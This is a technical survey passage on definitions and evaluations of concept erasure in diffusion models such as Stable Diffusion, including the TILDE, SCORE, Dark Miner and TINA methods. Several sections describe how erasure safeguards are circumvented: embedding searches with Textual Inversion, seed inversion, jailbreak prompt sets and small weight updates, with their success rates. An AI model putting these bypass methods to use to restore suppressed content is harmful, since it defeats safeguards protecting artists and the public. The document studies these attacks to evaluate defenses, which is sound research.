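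### Whether any model can satisfy it

Retraining satisfies the definition trivially. Guo and colleagues note that ignoring the old model and training a new one on the remaining data achieves $\varepsilon=0$. The question is whether any method that needs less computation than full retraining also satisfies the definition.

Training in separate parts reduces the retraining needed to delete an example. Ginart and colleagues list this among their design principles as modularity, and Thudi and colleagues describe a well-known version called SISA. In SISA, the developer divides the data into several non-overlapping parts, trains one network on each, and combines their outputs. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the network trained on it.

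The idea carries over to diffusion models. Suppose that part $k$ holds a share $\lambda_k$ of the data and has its own denoiser $\epsilon_k$. To draw from the mixture of all the parts, the sampler uses a weighted average of their noise predictions at each step:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\sum_k w_k\,\epsilon_k(z_t,t,e(y)),\qquad w_k\propto\lambda_k\,p_k(z_t\mid y).$$

If all the Van Gogh pictures are in part 7, the developer drops $\epsilon_7$ and rescales the remaining weights. The result is the model the same procedure would have built without part 7, so it meets the strict form with $\varepsilon=\delta=0$ and needs no retraining.

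The guarantee holds only if the developer sorts the concept's examples into their own part before training begins and all the shared components are free of the concept. If 213,000 Van Gogh images are spread at random over 20 parts, every part contains thousands of them and every denoiser needs retraining. If all 20 denoisers started from Stable Diffusion, they inherited what it learned about Van Gogh, and a text encoder trained on images may also have learned something about him. The combined model may also be worse than one trained on everything, because denoisers trained on separate parts learn less from one another's data.

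*Opt-In Art*, which has a nearly art-free base model and a separate add-on for each artist, comes close to meeting these conditions in practice. Deleting an artist's add-on restores exactly the model that would have existed without training on that add-on's paintings. The guarantee doesn't cover the few artworks that the filters missed in the base model's training data. Bogen and colleagues stress that developers can't retrofit this structure to a finished model. Stable Diffusion learned from all its pictures in one shared set of weights, and retraining is the only procedure known to meet the strict form for a model of that kind.

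## Limits on the output distribution

A painter who wants imitations to stop cares about how often a model produces them. A definition can limit that rate directly. In its simplest form, it sets a ceiling $\delta$ on the average leak rate over a fixed population of prompts:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,P(C\mid y)\le\delta .$$

Anyone with a detector for the concept can test a limit on the output distribution by drawing prompts from the population, generating an image for each and counting the images that contain the concept. The test doesn't require a retrained model or access to the weights.

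The limit is easy to meet without removing much. The ruined model passes because its output is random noise, which practically never forms a Van Gogh. Even the original model can pass. If one prompt in a thousand is for a Van Gogh and no other prompt produces one, the original model's average leak rate is at most 0.1%, so it meets a limit of 0.1% without any erasure. Restricting the population to prompts that name the painter prevents this, but an average of 0.1% still allows one prompt in a thousand to leak every time, and anyone who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly.

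### The smallest change that meets the limit

George and colleagues add a second requirement, which rules out the ruined model. Among all the distributions that meet the limit, the erased model should have the one closest to the original:

$$\min_p\;\sum_y\pi(y)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid y)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y\pi(y)\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid y)}[E(x)]\le\delta .$$

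The function $E(x)\ge 0$, the forget energy, measures how strongly an image shows the concept. If $E$ is 1 for images in $C$ and 0 for all others, its average is the leak rate and the constraint is the simple limit above. The solution is

$$p^*(x\mid y)=\frac{p_0(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(y)},\qquad Z(y)=\int p_0(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}\,dx ,$$

with a single number $\beta\ge0$ for all prompts.

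George and colleagues derive this with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter route. Writing out the definition of KL divergence shows that, for any candidate $p$ and any prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)+\beta\,\mathbb E_p[E]=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)-\ln Z(y).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$ is smallest when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ minimises the left-hand side. When $\beta$ is set so that the average energy of $p^*$ is exactly $\delta$, every other candidate that meets the limit has an average energy no higher than that of $p^*$, so its divergence from the original must be larger. If the original model already meets the limit, $\beta$ is zero and the distribution stays the same.

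Suppose a prompt produces a Van Gogh 80% of the time, another painting 15% and a photograph 5%. Full removal, the limit as $\beta\to\infty$, leaves 75% other paintings and 25% photographs, which keeps their ratio of three to one. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the original is $-\ln 0.2\approx1.61$ nats. A model that produced only the photographs would also remove the Van Goghs, but its divergence would be larger, at $-\ln 0.05\approx3.00$ nats.

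With $e^{-\beta}=0.01$, the three weights become 0.008, 0.15 and 0.05. After normalization, about 3.8% of outputs are Van Goghs, and the KL divergence from the original distribution falls to 1.39 nats. A filter that misses 1% of Van Goghs and redraws whenever it detects one gives exactly the same distribution. The final share of Van Goghs is higher than the miss rate because 80% of draws are Van Goghs, and each redraw can produce another one that the filter misses.

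More generally, the solution multiplies the odds of a leak by the same factor for every prompt:

$$\frac{P^*(C\mid y)}{1-P^*(C\mid y)}=e^{-\beta}\,\frac{P_0(C\mid y)}{1-P_0(C\mid y)} .$$

The minimum-change solution barely reduces the concept for prompts that almost always produce it. With the same $\beta$ as before, a prompt that produced a Van Gogh 99.9% of the time still produces one 91% of the time, and a prompt that always produced one is unaffected. This worsens the weakness of the average limit, because the concept still appears most often for the prompts that produced it most easily. Setting a separate limit, and so a separate $\beta$, for each prompt would fix this for the prompts on the list.

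The minimum-change solution only rescales the probabilities of images the original model already produces, whereas a retrained model can produce a new style, such as the wrong "Van Gogh" style that Cho and colleagues observed. Suppose the original model produces such a style for the example prompt once in 10,000 images, while a retrained model produces it 97% of the time and a photograph otherwise. The retrained model is then about 8.9 nats from the original. Full removal is 1.61 nats from the original and would raise the style's share only from 0.01% to 0.05%.

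The never-trained model may therefore meet the leak limit, if it doesn't generalise to the concept, but still miss the minimum-change target by a wide margin. A model that meets the target exactly would then fail the retraining definition.

### TILDE in practice

TILDE, the method George and colleagues built on this target, can't use an ideal judge for $E$. It takes the average CLIP similarity $s(x)$ between the image and a few short descriptions such as "Van Gogh style", and sets

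$$\beta E(x)=\lambda\big(e^{\alpha\,(s(x)-\tau)}-1\big)\quad\text{if } s(x)>\tau ,$$

and zero otherwise. For styles, $\alpha$ is 10 and $\tau$ is 0.20. George and colleagues try values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 5 and keep the smallest that forgets reliably.

The choice of $\lambda$ strongly affects the result. If all the Van Goghs in the example had a similarity of 0.30 and the other images stayed below the threshold, the exact target would still contain 42% Van Goghs at $\lambda=1$, but only 0.07% at $\lambda=5$. The procedure doesn't use a value of $\delta$. George and colleagues acknowledge that setting the strength directly means solving a relaxed problem, with a penalty in place of a limit.

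The method trains a small add-on to the denoiser. At each step of the sampler, the add-on should shift probability towards latents from which more harmless images are still reachable. Writing $F_t(z_t,y)$ for that reachable weight, the condition is

$$\frac{p_u(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)}{p_0(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)}=\frac{F_{t-1}(z_{t-1},y)}{F_t(z_t,y)} .$$

Multiplying over all the steps cancels the intermediate terms and leaves $F_0/F_T$. If $F_0$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$ and $F_T$ is the same for every seed, the images follow the target distribution exactly. The second assumption is reasonable for a sampler that adds noise at every step, but not for a deterministic one, where the seed alone determines the image. Training can only approach the condition, and George and colleagues don't claim that a training loss of zero would guarantee it.

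In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about the images. The tests included Van Gogh's style.

| Method | Images without the style | Related concepts kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TILDE | 95% | 75% | 86% |
| Concept Ablation | 95% | 81% | 85% |
| ESD (cross-attention version) | 81% | 75% | 81% |
| UCE | 49% | 91% | 89% |
| MACE | 100% | 0% | 0% |

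TILDE forgets well, but for this concept it does no better overall than Concept Ablation, an older method that trains the model to treat the unwanted prompt like a more general one. Its advantage is clearer for objects, where it removed the target from 97% of images on average, compared with 61% for Concept Ablation. These figures come from about 160 images per concept. Finding no leaks in that many images would only show that the leak rate is below about 2%, so the experiment can't test a limit of 0.1%.

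MACE, designed to erase many concepts at once, produced a real example of the ruined model, which a leak limit alone would have ranked first. This was probably a failed run and not a property of the method, since MACE kept 85% of unrelated concepts when the target was Pikachu.

Two variations on the Pikachu experiment support the minimum-change requirement. When George and colleagues removed the threshold $\tau$, so that every image carried some penalty, Pikachu vanished completely but the model kept only 8% of related concepts. When they replaced the target distribution with a reward for images without Pikachu, forgetting stayed at 98%, but the model kept only 33% of unrelated concepts, down from 88%. A reward lets a model make the same few safe pictures every time, whereas a target distribution specifies how often each harmless picture should appear.

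George and colleagues also measured FADE, the distance from a retrained model, averaged over Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet. TILDE scored best at 130, followed by UCE at 138. But on the same benchmark, Cho and colleagues found that the base model averaged 93 before any erasure, and that two retrained models differed by about 1. The scores from the two experiments are only roughly comparable, since SHS averaged 150 in one and 169 in the other. Still, TILDE probably left the model further from a retrained one than it was before erasure, which is unsurprising given its target.

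George and colleagues made their reference models by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the benchmark with one style left out. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already been trained on the real painters' work, so the reference models had been too. The same is probably true of Cho and colleagues' reference models.

### Copying the answer to another prompt

Many fine-tuning methods have a different target. They choose a substitute prompt $a$, called the anchor, and train the model to respond to the unwanted prompt as the original responds to the anchor. For Van Gogh, the anchor might be "a painting" or the empty prompt. Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence*, put these methods into one formula:

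$$\min_u\;\mathbb E\Big[D_f\big(p_0(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,a)\,\|\,p_u(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)\big)\Big],\qquad D_f(p\,\|\,q)=\int q\,f\!\left(\frac pq\right)dx .$$

Here $f$ is any convex function with $f(1)=0$, and $f(r)=r\ln r$ gives the KL divergence. Since each denoising step is a Gaussian with fixed variance, the KL version reduces to the squared error $m$ between two noise predictions, which is the usual training loss. The squared Hellinger distance gives $-e^{-m}$, and the $\chi^2$ divergence gives $e^{m}$. The Hellinger version multiplies the ordinary gradient by $e^{-m}$, so samples with large errors have less influence on the weight updates. Novello and colleagues found that the Hellinger version consistently beat the squared error in several settings.

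However, all these versions have the same optimum, at which the model produces the anchor's images, so the choice of $f$ affects training but not the meaning of removal. The formula also sets no leak limit. If the anchor is "a painting of a village at night" and 2% of its images imitate *The Starry Night*, a perfectly trained model will have a 2% leak rate on the Van Gogh prompt too.

In the minimum-change definition, other common divergences give the same answer as KL if the energy is yes-or-no, each prompt has its own limit, and the divergence is finite. For each of these divergences, the smallest change that moves enough probability out of $C$ preserves the proportions among the harmless images and among the remaining unwanted ones.

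Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, look only at finished images, not at each denoising step. Their objective for an unwanted prompt $y$ is to minimise

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p_u(\cdot\mid y)}\big[\log p_u(y\mid x)\big],$$

so that an image says as little as possible about the prompt behind it. A second term keeps the images for neutral prompts close to the original's. By Bayes' rule, the first term equals $\mathrm{KL}(p_u(x\mid y)\,\|\,p_u(x))$ plus a constant. The derivation then puts the original model's overall distribution $p_0(x)$ in place of $p_u(x)$, and the final loss is the squared distance between two images made from the same seed. One comes from the erased model with the unwanted prompt, and the other from the original model with an empty prompt.

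The optimum is therefore another anchor, the empty prompt. Given "a dog in the style of Van Gogh", a perfectly trained model would generate what the original model generates from an empty prompt, so it would lose the dog as well as the style. The minimum-change target would keep the dog as long as the original model sometimes drew it in another style.

The method switches off neurons and passes the training signal back through every step of generation. On FLUX.1-Schnell, a model with 12 billion parameters, it reduced the share of images with nudity from 64% to 4% for ordinary prompts. For three sets of attack prompts from a method called Ring-A-Bell, the share remained between 12% and 19%. The model would therefore meet an average limit of 5% on the ordinary prompts but not on the attack prompts. Some targets were also much harder to remove than others. Guns, knives and drugs still appeared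 in 43% of the images generated from prompts for them. Art styles appeared in 1%, though the rate in the original FLUX was only 37%.

### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

Copyright lawyers usually ask about a particular picture, not a whole style. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a definition for this case called near access-freeness. For each protected work $w$, let $p_{-w}$ be a "safe" model trained without it. A model $p$ satisfies the definition with parameter $k$ if, for every protected work and every prompt,

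$$\max_x\;\log_2\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p_{-w}(x\mid y)}\le k .$$

No image, and hence no set of images, can be more than $2^k$ times as likely under the protected model as under the safe model. If the safe model produces a near-copy of $w$ by accident once in a trillion images and $k$ is 20 bits, the protected model produces one at most about once in a million. The bound limits how much more likely an image can become but not how much less likely, so it's weaker than a match with a retrained model. It also doesn't constrain the weights.

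To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data into halves so that each protected work appears in only one. They train a model on each half, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and sample from a distribution proportional to $\min\{q_1,q_2\}$. A picture that only one model has memorised then becomes very unlikely. The bound is $k\le-\log_2(1-\mathrm{TV})$, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same set of images. If each model produces its own memorised picture half the time and the two otherwise agree, the combined model never produces either picture, and $k$ is at most 1 bit.

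Splitting the training data in half doesn't remove Van Gogh's style if both halves contain his pictures, because both models will learn it. Vyas and colleagues exclude styles on purpose, since copyright protects a specific expression and not a style. But they suggest grouping works by author, and putting all of Van Gogh's pictures in one half would extend the method to his style. The developer would have to find them all before training, as with the separate denoisers in the previous section.

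A small $k$ is also not enough when a user can prompt the model many times. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness with an arbitrarily small $k$ and still let a user reconstruct its entire training set. The proof uses a contrived model that answers each prompt with a slightly biased coin flip, and the direction of the bias reveals one bit of the data. With $k=0.01$, heads can come up at most 50.35% of the time, and a user needs about 190,000 flips to identify the bit with 99.9% confidence. This attack is slow, but the definition does not rule it out. Cohen notes that the definition may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

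Cohen's replacement covers the user's whole session. It applies to users who would copy a protected work with probability at most $b$ if the model had been trained without that work, and requires that they copy it with probability at most $\kappa$ when using the real model. Cohen proves that training with differential privacy achieves this if at most one training item derives from each protected work. The web images used to train Stable Diffusion are far from meeting that condition.

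### Independence is not absence

*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a criterion based on mutual information. Let $N$ (written $C$ in the paper) be 1 if a prompt contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let $X$ be the generated image. The criterion requires $I(N;X)=0$, meaning that the image carries no information about whether the prompt contained the concept. The paper's method, SCORE, trains a second network to predict $N$ from the image while training the image model to make those predictions fail.

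Suppose the concept is churches. A model that draws a church for every prompt has a leak rate of 100%, but it satisfies the criterion perfectly because its pictures don't reveal which prompts asked for one. It would satisfy the criterion for any other concept for the same reason. A model that draws a lighthouse for every prompt that asks for a church, and for no other prompt, never leaks but fails the criterion completely, because each lighthouse reveals that the prompt asked for a church.

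A model can also fail the criterion for reasons unrelated to the concept. If people who ask for Van Gogh request villages more often than other users do, a model that ignores his name will still draw more villages for them, so its images contain information about $N$.

Some of Fu and colleagues' theorems hold. If the two kinds of prompt produce the same distribution of images, the information is zero. The outputs of an ideal discriminator also give a valid upper bound on the information. The theorems meant to derive security from these results mostly don't follow.

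One proposal extends independence between the image and $N$, which indicates whether the prompt names Van Gogh, to any adversarial choice of prompts. A counterexample needs only four equally common prompts, two that name Van Gogh and two that don't. In each pair, the model generates a Van Gogh for one prompt and a dog for the other. The image is therefore independent of $N$, but an attacker who repeats the first prompt in a pair gets a Van Gogh every time.

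Another theorem gives an upper bound of $\log\frac{1}{1-2e}$ on the information, where $e$ is the error rate of the best discriminator. This bound is zero for a perfect discriminator, even though the image then reveals $N$ completely. It is infinite when the discriminator does no better than chance, although the information is then zero. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, which here gives a lower bound, not an upper one. With equally common classes, a correct upper bound is $1-2e$ bits.

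Fu and colleagues also conclude that independence still holds when prompts combine concepts, and that erasing several concepts one by one erases them jointly. Both claims fail for a model that draws a Van Gogh exactly when the prompt mentions either Van Gogh or a dog, but not both. If the prompt mentions each with probability one half, independently of the other, the picture is independent of each mention alone. But someone who knows that the prompt didn't mention a dog can tell from the picture whether it mentioned Van Gogh.

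A simple counterexample also refutes the claimed trade-off that every erasure method must either leave some information or damage other images. A system that replaces each prompt naming the concept with a random neutral prompt, and leaves all other prompts alone, reveals nothing about $N$ and changes no neutral image. Finally, the theorem that an attacker's chance of success falls exponentially with the number of queries does not follow from independence, because the model that only draws churches produces a church on the attacker's first query.

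Fu and colleagues report that a detector recognised the erased concept in 0.4% of SCORE's images, and that 2.3% of jailbreak prompts succeeded, compared with 25.7% for MACE. These ordinary leak measurements support SCORE as a method of suppression, but they don't support its proofs. Fu and colleagues also warn that unusual paraphrases may still bring back traces of a concept.

### What the limit leaves in the weights

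With a perfect judge, the filtered model meets the average limit with $\delta=0$, as long as no prompt produces the concept every time. It is also the exact minimum-change solution, because its distribution is $p^*$ in the limit as $\beta\to\infty$. A real filter needs to be very accurate. To bring a prompt that produces Van Goghs 80% of the time down to a leak rate of 0.1%, it can miss only about one Van Gogh in 4,000.

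A model with a filter on its outputs still has its original weights. A definition that only limits the output distribution can't distinguish this model from one that has the same output distribution but has lost the ability to generate images in Van Gogh's style. It therefore defines removal poorly, even if it defines suppression well.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can reasonably reply that it needs only suppression, because its users see only images and the painter's complaint is about images. Vyas and colleagues similarly argue that a model whose weights encode the whole training set may well not infringe copyright through its outputs, so long as it never generates anything similar to the protected works. For such a company, a low leak rate on the prompts its users send matters more than a proof about the weights, although it would still need to worry about users who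 search for prompts that still produce the concept.

The reply doesn't work for models that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion, because users can leave out the filter. Novello and colleagues call this the main drawback of such safeguards. Without the filter, the leak rate for the example prompt goes from zero back to 80%.

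## No input produces the concept: the worst case over prompts, embeddings and seeds

An average leak limit tolerates a prompt that produces the concept every time, as long as few people use it. A worst-case definition closes this gap by limiting the leak rate of each input separately. For a set $V$ of allowed inputs and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it requires

$$\sup_{v\in V}\;\Pr_{\xi}\big(g(v,\xi)\in C\big)\le\varepsilon ,$$

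where the supremum is the highest leak rate that any allowed input reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. Most of the definition's content lies in the choice of $V$. If $V$ contains only texts, a useful model could perhaps meet it. If users may also choose the seed, no diffusion model without a filter can meet it, not even one that never saw the concept.

### Every text

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 accepts at most 75 tokens, from a vocabulary of about 49,400. That allows roughly $10^{352}$ prompts. The number is finite, so some prompt has the highest leak rate, but there are too many prompts to find it by trying them all.

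Meng and colleagues use this worst prompt, $y^*$, to bound the average leak rate:

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,P(C\mid y)\;\le\;P(C\mid y^*)\sum_y\pi(y)=P(C\mid y^*).$$

A bound on the worst prompt holds for every population of prompts, so a developer who can establish it doesn't need to guess what users will type.

The Dark Miner method tries to lower this bound in a loop. It searches for an embedding that helps the model denoise a few pictures of the concept, generates an image from it, and uses CLIP to check whether the image resembles the concept. If it does, the method trains the model to respond to that embedding as the original model responds to "a photo". A different embedding is then the worst case, so the loop repeats. It ends when the image generated from a newly found embedding doesn't resemble the concept, according to CLIP.

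The inequality is correct, but Dark Miner doesn't measure the worst-case leak rate on its right-hand side. An embedding found by search leaks at most as often as the worst one, and usually less often, so the average leak rate could be higher than the found embedding's. When the loop ends, we know only that the last search failed.

Dark Miner also searches the embeddings, a larger set than the texts. An embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 consists of 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 in all. A model that is safe for every embedding is safe for every text, but the reverse doesn't hold. A leak from an embedding that no text produces matters only if users can insert embeddings directly.

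### Every seed

Someone who runs the model on their own computer can choose the seed as well. With a deterministic sampler, each pair of prompt and seed has a leak rate of either 0 or 1, so the model meets a tolerance below 1 only if no pair produces the concept.

No unfiltered diffusion model can satisfy this. If its steps are very small, a deterministic sampler behaves like a flow, in which the latent moves with a velocity that depends on its position and the time:

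$$\frac{dz}{dt}=h(z,t,e(y)).$$

When $h$ is smooth, exactly one path passes through each position at each moment, so paths never merge. We can therefore start from any finished latent and follow its path back to a seed. A latent that decodes to *The Starry Night* has a seed in the original model, the erased model and the never-trained model, though which seed it is depends on the weights.

Real samplers take a few dozen finite steps, and the conclusion survives. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, rearrange the formula of DDIM, a standard deterministic sampler, into

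$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,e(y)),$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ come from the noise schedule. Going backwards, we know $z_{t-1}$ and need a $z_t$ that solves this equation. The unknown appears on both sides, so a solution is a fixed point, a latent that the right-hand side maps to itself.

Such a point always exists in Stable Diffusion. A normalising layer near the end of the denoiser keeps the length of the predicted noise below some bound $B$. The right-hand side therefore maps the ball of radius $|b_t|B$ around $a_tz_{t-1}$ into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem every continuous map from a ball into itself has a fixed point. Repeating this for each step gives a seed for any finished latent, whatever the network has learned.

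It also rules out a tolerance of zero when users choose only the text. A slightly altered picture of a church still shows a church, and the sampler is continuous, so seeds close enough to the one we found also produce churches. A random seed has a nonzero chance of being one of them, so every prompt in an unfiltered model of this kind has a leak rate above zero. The formal goal that Meng and colleagues set, no leak from any text, is therefore unattainable.

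In *TINA*, Xiang and colleagues used inversion, the search for the seed that generates a given picture, to make erased models reproduce pictures of the erased concept from an empty prompt. Every latent has a seed in every such model, so these reproductions can't prove that the visual knowledge persists, although *TINA* presents each one as definitive proof.

Five months later, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported the missing control, which inverted pictures through a denoiser with random weights. Such a denoiser contains no information about any picture. After ordinary, approximate inversion, classifiers still recognised Van Gogh's style in 48% of the reconstructions and Taylor Swift's face in 86%. With the more exact inversion from *TINA*, the figures rose to 60% and 88%. A more accurate search therefore made the random network appear to hold more knowledge of the concepts.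 The picture comes from the seed, which the search computed from the picture itself and which contains as many numbers as the finished latent.

### Every likely seed

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, had already proposed a weaker requirement: an erased model should have no likely seed that produces a high-quality picture of the concept. They tested nine erasure methods on up to six concepts each: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). For each picture of a concept, they searched for a seed, ran the erased model from it with the picture's caption as the prompt, and compared the result with the original.

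The average reconstruction quality was about 25 decibels or higher for every combination of method and concept. At that level, the typical pixel error is about 5.6% of the range from black to white, so the reconstructions were close copies.

To judge whether the seeds were likely, Rusanovsky and colleagues computed each seed's negative log-likelihood under the Gaussian distribution from which the sampler draws. Let $L_E$ be the distribution of these values for pictures of the erased concept, $L_R$ the same for ordinary photographs from a collection called COCO, and $L_{\mathcal N}$ the same for seeds that the sampler draws itself. Their relative distance is

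$$d=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(L_E,L_{\mathcal N})}{\mathrm{EMD}(L_R,L_{\mathcal N})},$$

where EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the average distance by which values must shift to turn one distribution into the other. A large $d$ means that pictures of the erased concept need much stranger seeds than ordinary photographs do. The largest value in the study was 2.49, for ESD and parachutes. Many values were similar to those of the original model, and some were below 1. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased models do not forget.

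This conclusion depends on what "likely" means in 16,384 dimensions, the size of a Stable Diffusion seed. For a seed $z$ with $D$ numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

$$\tfrac D2\ln(2\pi)+\tfrac12\|z\|_2^2 ,$$

so it depends only on the seed's length. The likeliest seed by this formula is the one in which every number is zero. Its density is about $10^{3558}$ times that of a typical seed, yet the sampler never draws anything like it. The average squared length of a random seed is $D$, which gives a length of about $\sqrt{16{,}384}=128$, and almost all random seeds have lengths between 126 and 130. A seed should therefore count as plausible if it is typical, not if its density is high.

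Comparing whole distributions, as Rusanovsky and colleagues do, partly solves this problem, since seeds that are too short also increase the distance. But the ratio can hide a large distance common to both sets. Random seeds have negative log-likelihoods with a standard deviation of about 90. If the seeds for ordinary photographs and those for pictures of the erased concept were both 500 away from the average, $d$ would equal 1, although the sampler would practically never draw either kind. In the study's histograms for nudity, the distributions of both sets of inverted seeds do differ from the sampler's.

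Length is also a weak test of whether a seed looks like noise. A seed in which all 16,384 numbers equal 1 has a length of 128 and the likelihood of a typical seed, but no randomness. A seed containing a faint outline of a church could pass the same test.

At each step of its search, *TINA+* penalises latents whose squared length falls more than ten standard deviations below the value expected from adding noise to the picture. For a finished seed, the threshold is a length of about 121. With this penalty and a noisier starting point for the search, the random network no longer reproduced Van Gogh's style or Taylor Swift's face in any of the 50 pictures per concept. On erased models, the search still succeeded in 92% of cases on average for nudity across eight methods, and in 67% for Van Gogh's style. Against STEREO, it recovered the style in 46% of cases, while a leading search over prompts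 recovered it in none.

These results are better evidence than *TINA*'s, but a random network is a weak control because it can't draw anything. A model trained on millions of pictures without any Van Goghs can still draw edges, trees and brushstrokes, and it may well be able to reconstruct a Van Gogh from a seed of normal length. People routinely use inversion to edit photographs that weren't in the model's training data. The comparisons in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, with the unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4 and with COCO photographs, don't settle this either, because both use models that learned the concept. Rusanovsky and colleagues define memory as the ability to generate a picture, whether that ability comes from training or from generalisation, so a model never trained on Van Goghs could still count as remembering them.

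A sounder definition would use the probability that a random seed produces the concept. This probability is the leak rate for the prompt. Made precise this way, the requirement that no likely seed produce the concept is again a worst case over prompts, with the seed drawn at random.

Many programs fall between these cases because they let users choose a seed by number, often from about 4.3 billion possibilities, and then expand that number into noise. The user can't encode a picture in such a number. But if a prompt produces the concept for one in a million random seeds, about 4,300 of these numbers will produce it every time they are used with that prompt. The rate must be well below one in 4 billion to make it likely that none of them does.

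### Whether a found embedding reveals or teaches

Searches over embeddings raise a similar dispute, and it is harder to settle. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, attacked seven erasure methods with a tool called Textual Inversion. The tool invents a word and adjusts its vector $v$ until the model, with its weights frozen, denoises a set of example pictures well:

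$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,v)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Putting the invented word into a prompt often made the model generate the concept again. On average across ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the object in 0.2% of the pictures ESD's model made from the object's name, but in 60.1% of those made from the invented word. For UCE the share rose from 2.9% to 59.4%, and for Concept Ablation from 0.04% to 45.5%. For the original model, given the object's name, it was 77.9%. Pham and colleagues infer that these methods work much like input filters, blocking the known words but leaving the concept reachable through other vectors.

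Another possible explanation is that Textual Inversion taught the erased model what a church looks like. The method was designed to teach a frozen model new concepts from a user's own pictures, such as what their cat looks like.

Some measurements fit this explanation. In one study, 50 participants gave pictures made with the invented word higher ratings for resemblance to an artist's style than pictures the original model made from the artist's name. With Safe Latent Diffusion, the invented word produced a recognisable garbage truck 94.8% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the name in the original model. The learned vector evidently carries some information that the name doesn't.

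Pham and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran two controls. They compared concepts that are common in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with others that are probably absent from it. They also trained two small models from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and left one digit out of the second model's data. In both experiments, Textual Inversion worked significantly worse for concepts that were absent or rare in the training data.

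The digit experiment has the right design, but its model was trained on far less varied data than Stable Diffusion. A model trained on only nine digits has little from which to build a tenth, while one trained on images of most of the visible world can combine familiar parts into an unfamiliar object or style. In the other experiment, the rare concepts may simply have been harder to generate.

A decisive control would run the same search, with the same example pictures and number of steps, on an erased model and on a model of the same size and quality that was never trained on the concept. If the search produced the concept 60% of the time in the erased model and 5% in the other, most of the success would reflect knowledge the erased model had retained. A 60% success rate in both would indicate that the concept was coming from the search itself.

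The worst-case definition itself takes no side in this dispute. It counts every allowed input that produces the concept, wherever the information came from. If $V$ contains all embeddings, a never-trained model may therefore fail. Someone who wants the definition to capture removal could instead require the erased model to be no easier to prompt than the never-trained one:

$$\sup_{v}P_u(C\mid v)\;\le\;\sup_{v}P_n(C\mid v)+\varepsilon ,$$

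where $u$ marks the erased model and $n$ the never-trained one. This version excuses whatever an embedding can teach, but it brings back the need for a retrained model.

Pham and colleagues do not let the attacker change the weights, since anyone with enough example pictures could then train the concept back in. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) finds that minor updates to the weights are often enough to restore an erased concept.

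### Seven methods under the same probes

Lu and colleagues ran the same tests on seven erasure methods. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 13 concepts: ten kinds of object and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Five of the methods (UCE, RECE, STEREO and two versions of ESD) modify how the model responds to prompts. RECE repeats UCE's kind of edit for embeddings that still produce the concept. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the other layers. The sixth method, gradient ascent, reverses the ordinary training objective, so the model gets worse at denoising pictures of the concept. The seventh, the task vector method, trains a copy of the model on the concept, records how the weights changed, and moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

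Each cell below gives the share of images for which a classifier's top prediction was the object in question. The figures cover only the ten objects because Lu and colleagues scored styles by CLIP similarity.

| Method | Object's name | Embedding search | Prompt search | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
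| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

When the prompt is the object's name, every method looks successful and the differences are small, but the embedding search's success rate varies by a factor of more than 100 across methods. The search worked 71.2% of the time on UCE's model and almost never after gradient ascent, so searching alone isn't enough to make every network produce the object.

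But gradient ascent, like STEREO, also made the model much worse at drawing unrelated objects. A failed search on such a model may mean that the object is gone, or that the model has lost some of its ability to learn from an embedding. Comparing ESD-x with ESD-u is fairer because they preserve unrelated objects almost equally well. The search succeeded only half as often on ESD-u as on ESD-x. General damage can't easily explain that difference, so the layers that a method changes probably matter.

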